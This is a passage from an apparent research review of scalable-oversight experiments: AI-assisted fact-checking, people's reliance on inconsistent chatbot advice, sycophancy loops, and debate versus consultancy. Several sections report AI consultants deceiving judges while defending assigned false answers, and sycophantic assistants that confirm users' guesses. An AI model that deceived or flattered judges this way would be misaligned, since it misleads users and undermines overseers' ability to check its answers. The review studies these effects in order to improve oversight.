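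People may still value the uniformity. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. Respondents praised the reviews as more consistent and objective than human ones, but complained of nitpicking and factual errors. These opinions of the reviews don't show whether the readers' own verdicts became more consistent. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls for studies of how AI assistance affects the diversity of reviewers' opinions, and of whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

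### One fact-check, ten conditions

The most detailed comparison of displays comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, and trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct labels. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) described the experiment as "a kind of sandwich set up", because the assistant checked facts better than the participants but worse than experts.

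The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check a sentence in five steps. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotations as evidence, explained what the evidence implied for each claim, and judged whether the sentence was accurate. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while participants recruited online were right on 75.1% when working alone.

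The assistant's confidence in its verdict was low on 280 sentences, and it was right on only 60.5% of them. The researchers proposed leaving these sentences to people and using the assistant's verdict for the rest, so most of their results on assistance concern these 280. Unaided participants judged these sentences more accurately than the assistant did. In sandwiching, the assistant is usually the better judge, so the results may not carry over to questions that it answers well. They are still useful for studying stability because the assistant's own answers varied most on these sentences.

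The main experiment had ten conditions, with different participants in each. One group worked alone. Eight groups saw different parts of the assistant's output: the search results, the selected evidence, the reasoning, the judgments, and a confidence score. The last group saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. All the assisted groups read warnings that the assistant could be wrong.

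Only one display clearly improved overall accuracy. People who saw the search results and selected evidence, but not the assistant's reasoning or judgment, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those working alone (p = 0.023). Those who saw search results without the selected evidence were right 68.7% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from working alone.

The fuller displays helped more when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. People who saw everything except the confidence score scored 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, they did significantly worse than people working alone, as did people who saw everything and people who saw only the judgment and the confidence score. Jain and colleagues treat this as over-reliance. People who saw only the judgment also did worse, but the drop was not statistically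 significant.

### How closely verdicts followed the AI

One way to compare reliance is to subtract people's accuracy when the AI was wrong from their accuracy when it was right. People working alone also show a gap, because sentences that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. If the gap grows with assistance, people's accuracy has come to depend more on whether the AI is right.

Jain and colleagues report accuracy both when the AI was right and when it was wrong for people working alone and for those who saw the evidence. For people who saw everything except the AI's confidence, they report only accuracy when the AI was right (86%) and overall (69.8%). Since the AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences, this group's accuracy when it was wrong must have been about (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) ÷ 0.395, or 45%. The same weights reproduce the published overall scores for the other two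 groups, and the study's regression implies about 43%.

| What judges saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Gap | Verdicts matching the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 9.8 points | about 58% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 15.3 points | about 62% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | about 41 points | about 74% |

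The last column can be calculated from the two columns before the gap, because with only two possible verdicts a judge matches the AI whenever both are right or both are wrong. Its figures are slightly too high because the researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. Evidence improved accuracy but hardly increased agreement with the AI. The fuller display moved many more verdicts towards the AI's, but the gains and losses in accuracy largely cancelled out.

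This measures reliance across different sentences. Nobody reworded a sentence and collected a second verdict, so the study doesn't give a flip rate for any display.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how often the fuller display changed judges' verdicts. Judges working alone disagreed with the AI on about 42% of the 280 sentences. The display moved about half of these dissenting judges to the AI's side when the AI was right and about a quarter when it was wrong, so people distinguished good advice from bad to some extent.

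In the adoption model, partial reliance makes a judge's verdicts less stable if she decides anew each time she reads a page whether to follow the assistant. If every judge here did so, with the probabilities above, two readings of the same page would give different verdicts on about 18% of sentences for this reason alone. We can't tell from this experiment whether they did, because we would need repeated verdicts from the same people.

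### Showing both sides

People who saw two opposing fact-checks had an overall accuracy of 64.9%, the lowest of all ten conditions, although the difference from the 67.3% for people working alone could easily be chance. They didn't over-rely on the AI when it was wrong, but they didn't benefit when it was right either. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the assistance. The display had twice as much text as any other, and the researchers hadn't trained the assistant to argue for both sides. This was a single exchange without replies, so it isn't a good test of debate over several turns.

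A two-sided display could help stability. If rewording the sentence changes the assistant's verdict from "accurate" to "inaccurate", a judge who sees only that verdict and the reasons for it sees a completely different case. With a two-sided display, she still sees an argument for each verdict, so the change can affect her only through the quality of the arguments or a layout that favours one side. Ignoring the display would also protect her from the assistant's variation, but then there would be no point in providing it.

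### Paying for accuracy, and judges with practice

The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for anyone who was right on at least 80% of six or more sentences. The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of them. On sentences the AI got wrong, people working alone did somewhat better with the bonus than without it (67.1% against 61.4%), but people who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgments still did much worse than those working alone. Over-reliance in this task therefore doesn't seem to be just a lack of effort that money can fix, though a larger bonus might have had more effect.

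Practice mattered more. A later wave was open to earlier participants, many of whom had become better at the task. On the 280 difficult sentences, people working alone were right 74.1% of the time, and evidence no longer gave a significant benefit. People who saw the full output, including the confidence score, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly worse than with no help (p = 0.004). Without the confidence score, the display made no significant difference.

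Copying can explain the harm. If a judge who is right 74.1% of the time copies an AI that is right 60.5% of the time on a random 30% of the sentences, her accuracy drops to 70.0%. A less practised judge loses less accuracy by copying. A finding about how assistance affects verdicts may therefore hold only for people with a certain level of skill, and participants in a long experiment may move past that level before it ends.

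The later wave also provides some evidence of how displays affect the benefit of majority voting. Jain and colleagues collected more than three verdicts per sentence and reported the combined system's accuracy with single human verdicts and with majority votes. People decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, so a difference of 0.6 points in the whole system corresponds to about four points on the sentences they judged. By this estimate, the gain from voting was about four points both for people working alone and for those who saw evidence, but close to zero for those who saw the full output.

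We would expect this if the full output led people to make the same mistakes, while evidence left them to reach their own conclusions. The same pattern appears in the invented panel example, where a shared assistant removed most of the benefit of voting. The estimate comes from rounded figures and a few hundred sentences, so it could be off by a few points, and it doesn't measure flips.

### One verdict from fifty samples

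The assistant in the DeepMind study looked more consistent than it was. For each sentence, the researchers had it produce 50 separate fact-checks. They discarded any that failed a format check, leaving about 33 on average, and used the majority verdict as the assistant's verdict. They then took the fact-checks that agreed with the majority and picked the one scored highest by a model trained to predict human preferences. The ordinary displays showed judges output from only that fact-check. The confidence score was the share of fact-checks that agreed with the majority.

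For each of the 280 difficult sentences, at most 62% of the fact-checks agreed. Two fact-checks of the same sentence, picked at random, will therefore differ between 47% (2 × 0.62 × 0.38) and 50% of the time, with 50% reached when the fact-checks are evenly split. Someone who asked this assistant to check one of these sentences twice, and got a single fact-check each time, would get contradictory verdicts about half the time.

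Judges in the experiment never saw this inconsistency, because the researchers had chosen one output per sentence in advance. A fixed display also kept judges from discovering it by clearing the conversation and asking again, as some participants who chatted with the assistant in the Bowman experiment did. A confidence score shows some of the disagreement, but the researchers told participants to read it as the chance that the assistant's information had led it to the right verdict. Participants still over-relied on the assistant with both displays that included a judgment and a score.

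Saunders and colleagues showed labellers up to eight critiques, so anyone who read them all could see how much they varied. For the standard version of CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues searched through 28 candidate critiques and showed only the one that scored highest on a formula, which hid this variation.

Pooling fact-checks makes the assistant's verdict steadier, but less so on the closest questions. Suppose 62% of the fact-checks the assistant might produce would call a sentence accurate. Two single fact-checks would then differ 47% of the time, while two majority verdicts, each based on 33 fresh fact-checks, would differ only about 14% of the time. If the share were 55%, pooling would lower the rate only from 50% to about 40%.

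It can also make the assistant more sensitive to wording. Suppose a rewording lowers the share of fact-checks that call the sentence accurate from 62% to 42%. These are the expected rates for a sentence of this kind:

| | Verdicts differ on identical repeats | Verdicts differ between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One fact-check each time | 48% | 52% |
| Majority of 33 fact-checks each time | 22% | 77% |

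Single fact-checks vary so much at random that the effect of the wording barely shows. Pooling them removes much of this variation, and the two wordings then usually produce opposite verdicts. A judge who sees only the pooled verdict gets a firm "accurate" for one wording and an equally firm "inaccurate" for the other, and can't tell that the assistant was almost evenly divided on both. Pooling hides the effect of a rewording when the share of "accurate" fact-checks is well above half for both wordings. If the share had dropped from 90% to 75%, for example, the majority verdict would almost always have been "accurate" for both.

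However, voting makes only the verdict more stable. The quotations and reasoning on the judge's screen still come from a single fact-check, and another 50 fact-checks could produce the same majority verdict but quite different quotations. This affects the evidence display in particular, because people who use it never see the assistant's verdict and have to rely on the quotations the assistant selected.

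## When the assistant's advice depends on wording

When a rewording changes an assistant's advice, the person reading it may or may not change her verdict. The experiment that comes closest to measuring this used moral advice, where nobody can mark a verdict as right or wrong. A later experiment partly addresses this limitation by using factual questions.

### Opposite advice on one dilemma

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They worded the question in different ways, such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?", and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers on each side.

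A week later they showed the answers to people in the United States. Each participant read one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it by pushing a stranger off a bridge, which kills him. Participants also read one of the six answers, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor, and then judged whether the sacrifice was right. The experiment had 24 conditions, one for each combination of dilemma, label and answer.

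The advice changed verdicts on both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority. When the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, 63% of those advised to push the stranger thought it was right to do so, compared with 25% of those advised against it. As with the disease problem, this gap means that at least 38% of people would have given a different verdict after reading the opposite advice.

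Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the advice's influence. The better evidence for this is what participants afterwards said they would have decided alone. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so accurate answers would have been about the same whichever advice people had read. Instead, the answers differed in the direction of the advice, on both dilemmas and under both labels. Participants were also asked whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said yes, but this alone doesn't show that they underestimated its influence. Suppose the verdicts of 38% of people depend on the advice. Each of them would have reached some verdict without it, so only one of the two kinds of advice changes their mind. If half of them get each kind, the advice changes 19% of all verdicts, which is about the share of participants who said they would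 have judged differently.

### What the experiment leaves open

A perturbation affects the human verdict through the assistant only if it changes the assistant's output and the new output then changes the verdict. The experiment provides good evidence for the second step, because the researchers assigned the advice at random and did not reword the dilemmas.

It is less certain that wording changes the advice than that advice changes verdicts. *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, a preprint, reports that ChatGPT argued "randomly" for or against the sacrifice as the researchers rephrased the question and kept asking. It does not report how often ChatGPT contradicted itself when the wording stayed the same, so some or all of the contradictions could have been chance. The researchers also chose equal numbers of answers on each side, so the experiment can't show how often rewording reverses the advice.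 If rewording reversed the advice on 10% of questions, and reversed advice changed 38% of verdicts, rewording would change about 4% of verdicts through the advice.

The 38% may be too high. Of the 1,851 people recruited, the researchers analysed only the 767 (41%) who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. People who ignored the advice were probably less likely to remember it. If everyone excluded had ignored the advice completely, the gap among all participants would have been about 16 points.

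The experiment also differs from sandwiching. It had no expert check, and could hardly have had one, since moral philosophers disagree about these dilemmas. Participants didn't write the prompts and couldn't ask again, so they had no chance to discover that ChatGPT also argued for the other side.

### Follow-ups with and without arguments

In May 2023 the same researchers repeated the bridge experiment with 1,269 people, using two of the original answers. They reported the results in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). Some participants read the full answer, while others read only the recommendation. The table shows the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

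| Study and advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| First study, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Follow-up, moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Follow-up, moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

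Arguments made the advice seem more plausible but didn't make people follow it more. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people in a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice.

They also conclude that it makes almost no difference whether people know the advice comes from a chatbot. In the first study, advice had a smaller effect on the bridge dilemma when people knew it came from ChatGPT, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The switch dilemma showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.622). But the gap in the table is smaller for ChatGPT in all three comparisons, by 17, 14 and 5 points. Disclosure may well reduce the advice's influence a little, though it clearly doesn't stop people from following it.

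Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found a different result in Japan. He had GPT-4 write advice for each side and compared 1,814 people who read advice with 111 who answered without it. Advice changed verdicts on the switch dilemma but had no significant effect on the bridge dilemma, perhaps because pushing someone provokes stronger emotions. It also affected which of two surgeons people preferred, and advice in one direction affected whether they would wait a year for a larger payment. The large effect found earlier on the bridge dilemma may therefore depend on the participants, the text of the advice, or the exclusion of so many people from the analysis.

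Neither follow-up tested the first link with a newer model. Krügel and colleagues reused ChatGPT's answers from December 2022, and Ikeda asked GPT-4 to argue for a given side. Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since begun to recognize the trolley problem reliably and no longer takes sides. A newer assistant might therefore be less likely to reverse its advice on this dilemma, but it could still do so on less famous ones.

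### Right and wrong answers to the same question

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues test the second link on questions that have correct answers. They wrote 12 two-option questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). For each question, they had ChatGPT-4o argue for the correct answer and for the wrong one. They then asked 308 people eight questions each and showed them answers attributed to an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

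Kim and colleagues studied reliance, but they assigned correct and wrong answers at random, so their results also indicate how many verdicts depended on which answer people saw. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it, which is a lower bound on how many did.

| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Verdicts that depended on Theta's answer |
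|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | at least 45% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | at least 61% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | at least 42% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | at least 57% |

If a rewording changed an assistant's answer on questions like these, roughly half or more of the human verdicts would change too, an effect at least as large as on the bridge dilemma. The figures may be lower for questions people know more about, but researchers deliberately choose hard questions for sandwiching. Ostermaier also says in an interview with Jørgensen (2023), *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*, that people are easier to influence when they are unsure what to do.

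Explanations mattered here, although they had made no difference on the bridge dilemma, possibly because people can think of the arguments about the stranger for themselves, whereas an explanation about Brazil gives them figures they didn't have. Sources made people more accurate whether Theta was right or wrong, but their verdicts depended on Theta's answer almost as much as before. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source.

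### When people can see the contradiction

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the figures given were 213 million for Brazil's population and about 430 million for South America's. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A visible contradiction therefore removed the extra agreement that came with an explanation, but did little more.

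Kim and colleagues did not create these contradictions on purpose, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found a similar pattern, with 62% agreement when Theta's response was inconsistent and 75% overall. It reused the same task, so the choice of questions could explain both results.

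A judge can notice when an assistant contradicts itself within one answer, but if its answer changes with the wording of the question, she sees the contradiction only if she asks more than once. Kim and colleagues observed this in an earlier study. Sixteen people each answered three questions with ChatGPT-4o, then answered them again after more prompting. Some trusted ChatGPT less when it changed its answer, and others asked follow-up questions to find out which answer was right.

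That study also had people answer twice with an assistant, which is rare. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, or about 6%, and in two of those three, ChatGPT had switched from a wrong answer to a correct one. But the second attempt came within the same hour, so people could remember their first answer, and 47 cases are too few for a reliable rate.

Another option is to show people several answers from the start. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable but understood the passages better, and both effects were larger with two passages than with three. This suggests that conflict makes people read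 more carefully. However, understanding a passage isn't the same as judging whether it is true, and every participant got the same question.

Whether showing judges two answers would make their verdicts steadier depends on how they choose when the answers conflict. Consider again an assistant that gives one answer 80% of the time and a rival answer otherwise. A judge who sees one answer and follows it contradicts herself on 32% of repeats. If she sees two answers, they conflict 32% of the time, and choosing between them at random leaves her verdicts as unsteady as before. If she always chooses the more common answer when they conflict, she contradicts herself on about 8% of repeats. If she always chooses the rarer one, the rate rises to 46%.

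### When the judge's question shapes the answer

In most of these experiments the researchers chose what the assistant would say, but in a chat the judge's question partly determines it. A judge who suspects that the ibuprofen advice is dangerous may ask, "Isn't it risky to mix those?" An agreeable assistant will list the risks, and she will take the list as confirmation, even though her own suspicion prompted it. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user *sycophancy*.

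Search engines can create the same loop. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that people's beliefs shape their search terms, and that the narrow results then leave those beliefs largely in place. This also happened with ChatGPT. Prompting people to correct for the effect had limited success, but search engines and chatbots that gave broader answers made people more willing to change their minds.

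*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that the loop can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose the judge is 60% sure that the ibuprofen answer is sound. She tells the assistant her current guess, saying "sound" with probability 0.6 and "unsound" with probability 0.4. The assistant replies with one consideration. A typical consideration would be reassuring 80% of the time if the answer were sound and 30% of the time if it were unsound. By Bayes' rule, a reassuring reply should raise her confidence to 80% and a worrying one should lower it to 30%.

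A sycophantic assistant chooses which consideration to give her as if her guess were true. Her confidence that the answer is sound then averages 70% if she guessed "sound" (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30) and 45% if she guessed "unsound" (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30). The average over both guesses is still 60%, and none of these numbers depends on whether the answer really is sound, so she has learned nothing about ibuprofen. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same in general. They also show that if the assistant keeps giving evidence based on one guess, the person becomes more and more certain of it.

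To test this, they asked 557 people to find a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. Participants saw 2-4-6, stated a guess and their confidence in it, and then received a new example from GPT-5.1 in each of two further rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even. A natural first guess is "numbers that go up by two", and an example such as 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the rule.

Only 5.9% of those using the default chatbot found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5 points. The results were similar when the researchers told GPT-5.1 to choose examples that fitted the participant's guess, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 10 points. When the examples came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points. The loop can clearly occur with a recent model, but this puzzle makes it unusually likely. The participants'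 only evidence was the examples they were given, and examples that fit a narrow guess can't reveal a broader rule.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found the opposite overall effect across a more varied set of 30 tasks, including forecasting the stock market and sharing money. Their 1,500 participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI model before deciding, and others decided without a chat. The model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with a chat than without one. Making the model more sycophantic shrank this benefit, but people still ended up no further apart than without a chat.

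Conlon and Schwardmann think the model's replies contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. The rise in accuracy on tasks with correct answers supports this. If a rewording changes a judge's first impression, an informative assistant may therefore bring her verdicts on the two wordings closer together, even if it is somewhat sycophantic. An assistant that only gives her evidence for her first impression will tend to reinforce it.

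### The judge's wording and the experimenter's

Experimenters choose a perturbation without regard to the judge's beliefs, but a judge asks a leading question because of what she already believes. So if her question and her verdict favor the same answer, the assistant may have influenced her, or her belief may have produced both. Conlon and Schwardmann could separate these possibilities because they recorded people's leanings before the chat and had a group that decided without one.

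The two can also combine. Suppose the original page leads the judge to guess "sound" and the reworded page leads her to guess "unsound". With the sycophantic assistant above, her average confidence that the answer is sound would end at 70% for the original page and 45% for the reworded one, on opposite sides of 50%. An experimenter who pasted both pages directly into the assistant might see no change in its answer. The flip would still be transmission, because the rewording changed the judge's question and the question changed the assistant's reply.

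But a judge who is only 60% sure may guess differently even when nothing has changed. If she guesses afresh each time, with the probabilities above, her guesses on two readings of the same page will differ 48% of the time. The assistant will then confirm whichever guess she makes, which raises her noise floor even if the rewording has no effect on her.

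## One-sided advice and debate on the same question

A judge who asks a leading question can get an agreeable assistant to confirm her first guess. In a consultancy with a randomly assigned side, the experimenters settle which answer the consultant will defend before the judge types anything, so her guess can't influence it. Some judges hear a case for the true answer and others for the false one. Both groups answer the same question, so any systematic difference between their verdicts must come from the advice.

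### A lower bound from reversed advice

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and judges are right with probability a when the consultant argues for the true answer and b when it argues for the false one. If the same judges could hear both consultants, forgetting the first before hearing the second, their verdicts would differ on at least a fraction |a − b| of the questions. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, that is at least 30%. The same reasoning gave the lower bounds for the opposed advice about the trolley problem.

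Noise doesn't inflate this bound. A judge who guesses at random contradicts herself half the time, but she is right half the time with either consultant, so her |a − b| is zero. But the bound can be too low, because advice that attracts some judges and repels others may leave a and b equal. The usual upper limit, the sum of the two error rates, is (1 − a) + (1 − b) here.

In the adoption model, the gap also equals the rate at which judges adopt the consultant's verdict. Suppose a judge adopts it with probability r and otherwise gives her own verdict, which is right with probability h. Then a = r + (1 − r)h and b = (1 − r)h, so a − b = r. Random assignment therefore gives an estimate of this rate, which is hard to get from an assistant that is usually right, because a judge who agrees with it may have reached the same answer alone.

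A full reversal is the largest possible change in an assistant's verdict, and ordinary rewording may rarely cause one. Consultancy is therefore a strong test of how much a human's verdict depends on the advice, but it doesn't measure how often the advice would change.

### Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to act as both experts and judges. The two-choice questions came from QuALITY, a test about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. The expert acting as consultant could read the story, while the judge saw only the consultant's arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

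Judges were right in 74% of the 96 sessions with human consultants. Consultants with the false answer deceived them 40% of the time, so b is 0.60. If consultants had the true and false answers equally often, a is about 0.88, and the bound, a − b, is about 28 points. With so few sessions, the true gap could be from about 10 to 45 points.

In the adoption model, these figures give r = 0.28 and h = 0.60 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.83. But the judges knew nothing about the story at the start, so their "own" verdicts must have come largely from what the consultant told them. Even a dishonest consultant had to quote the story, and a judge could use the quotations while rejecting the conclusion. A judge can therefore depend on an assistant for evidence much more than |a − b| suggests.

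The same experiment used GPT-4 as a consultant in 76 sessions. Judges were right 74% of the time when it defended the true answer and 87% when it defended the false one. The bound is 13 points, but in the opposite direction, since judges were less likely to choose an answer when GPT-4 defended it. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could detect GPT-4's lies when it lied badly, but couldn't rule out that an honest consultant was lying. With about 38 sessions on each side, the difference could also be due to chance.

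If it isn't, the comparison suggests that dependence grows with the consultant's skill. GPT-4 in 2023 was much worse than a trained debater at defending a false answer, so its results probably understate how far a more persuasive model could sway people.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger experiment on the same kind of question, with AI models as consultants. Human judges were right 78% of the time. They did worse when the consultant defended the wrong answer, but the separate accuracies for consultants defending right and wrong answers appear only in a chart. The two accuracies average 78% and neither can exceed 100%, so the lower one is at least 56% and the gap is at most 44 points.

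AI judges may depend on a consultant much more than people do. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges scored 54% with a consultant, close to the 50% they would have scored by always copying it. Their accuracy could therefore have been up to 92 points higher when the consultant was right than when it was wrong. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested consultants that defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. The weaker AI judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. People in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment could tell the difference to some extent, although the task and assistant were different.

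### Adding an opponent

In a debate, each answer always has an advocate, so the advice as a whole can't reverse. An opposing debater can also supply what a consultant leaves out. Michael and colleagues read the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people, compared with 74% of the consultancies (p = 0.04). In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. If each question went to a second debate of the same kind, with the same error rate, the two verdicts could differ on at most twice that rate, which is 32% of questions in the first experiment and 24% in the second. The corresponding limits for consultancy are 52% and 44%. The limit on unstable verdicts is therefore lower for debate, but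 how often the verdicts would actually differ is unknown.

Both comparisons have limitations. Michael and colleagues added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over time. Khan and colleagues chose 21 of 30 judges partly by how well the judges agreed with one another, so those chosen may be more consistent than a typical group.

Hearing both sides can also reduce reliance in a less useful way, if people ignore the arguments. This may have happened in the DeepMind experiment, where people who saw two opposing fact-checks didn't over-rely on the assistant. Recchia and colleagues showed some participants two arguments before the chat, and this also reduced reliance without clearly improving accuracy. In the story experiments accuracy rose, so the judges must have used what they read, but they also had quotations they could trust.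 Khan and colleagues warn that without these, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. One pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned the flights and so held back an existing market. According to the false one, it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

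The study analysed 507 people in five conditions. Each person chose a statement, took part in one debate or consultancy, and then chose again, though one group answered a related question at the end instead. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. People in the debates read three rounds of arguments, while those with a consultant could ask it questions. The table compares the consultancy group with the main debate group.

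| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% (4 people) | 22.5% (18 people) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% (19 people) | 20.0% (16 people) |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

Accuracy rose after debate (p = 0.028) but barely changed after consultancy, even though 34 of the 80 people with a consultant changed their verdict. If the consultant's side is random, a judge who always follows the consultant would score 50%, and so would one who ignores it and guesses. Carro and colleagues don't report accuracy by the consultant's side, so |a − b| can't be calculated. The number of changed verdicts suggests that people did not ignore the consultant. They also ended up more confident than the people who read a debate.

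Consultancy and debate differed most in how often people abandoned correct verdicts. Of the people who started out right, 18 of 41 (44%) gave up the right answer after a consultancy, compared with 4 of 38 (11%) after a debate. People who started out wrong changed their verdicts at similar rates, 41% after consultancy and 35% after debate. Debate seems to have helped people keep a correct verdict more than it helped them find one.

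Some of these changes would have happened anyway. People who were only 57% or 58% sure might well have changed a guess, and nobody answered twice with nothing in between, so we don't know how often answers change by chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why debate produced nearly five times as many corrections as new mistakes, but it could account for a good part of the changes after consultancy.

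The improvement after debate is also probably smaller than the headline figure of 16 points. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across the 324 members of all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 corrections and 25 new mistakes. This gain of about ten points is a better estimate, and it is very unlikely to be chance.

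The conditions also ran as separate surveys, and average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. A group that only read would have matched the debate readers more closely than one that asked questions.

In a further condition, 89 people read one debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. For example, someone who had read about the supersonic ban might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group was right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores of this group and the main debate group as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could carry over fully or hardly at all.

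### Judges who begin on opposite sides

Before the specific question, each participant said which of two general statements about the topic was true. One topic, for example, was whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The answers divided participants into those with a true general belief and those with a false one. If debate makes verdicts depend less on a judge's initial belief, the two groups' verdicts should end up closer together.

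Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment with AI judges, using a system prompt to give each one a true or false general belief. The table shows how often each group chose the true specific statement. The human debate figures combine the three groups that read a debate, and the AI figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.

| | True general belief | False general belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, before debate | 64.6% | 28.0% | 37 points |
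| People, after debate | 70.2% | 44.1% | 26 points |
| People, before consultancy | 60.4% | 37.5% | 23 points |
| People, after consultancy | 58.3% | 34.4% | 24 points |
| AI judge, before debate | 91.4% | 13.1% | 78 points |
| AI judge, after debate | 93.4% | 8.1% | 85 points |
| AI judge, before consultancy | 92.0% | 11.0% | 81 points |
| AI judge, after consultancy | 75.0% | 21.0% | 54 points |

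Debate brought people's verdicts closer together, mainly because those with a false belief corrected themselves, but the verdicts still differed often. Two people picked at random, one from each camp, would have disagreed about 56% of the time before the debate and about 52% after it, if we treat all the questions as alike. None of the changes within a single camp was statistically significant in the original analysis, so the pattern is only suggestive.

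Salman Rahman and colleagues had asked a similar question in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which judges with mainstream or sceptical views assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues write that debate did better than consultancy in that study, but that human accuracy improved less than in their own experiment. This comparison doesn't settle whether debate brought the opposed judges' verdicts closer together, because it concerns only accuracy.

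The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, reacted in the opposite way to people. Debate pushed it further towards the belief it had been given, while consultancy moved it away. This may be partly due to the prompt, which instructed the judge to consider its prior belief but revise it for strong enough reasons. Other models reacted differently. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a false belief, it went from 3.5% to 20.2% correct after debate. An experimenter who used Claude Sonnet 4 in place of people would have concluded that debate drives judges with opposing beliefs further apart.

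### What a second debate might change

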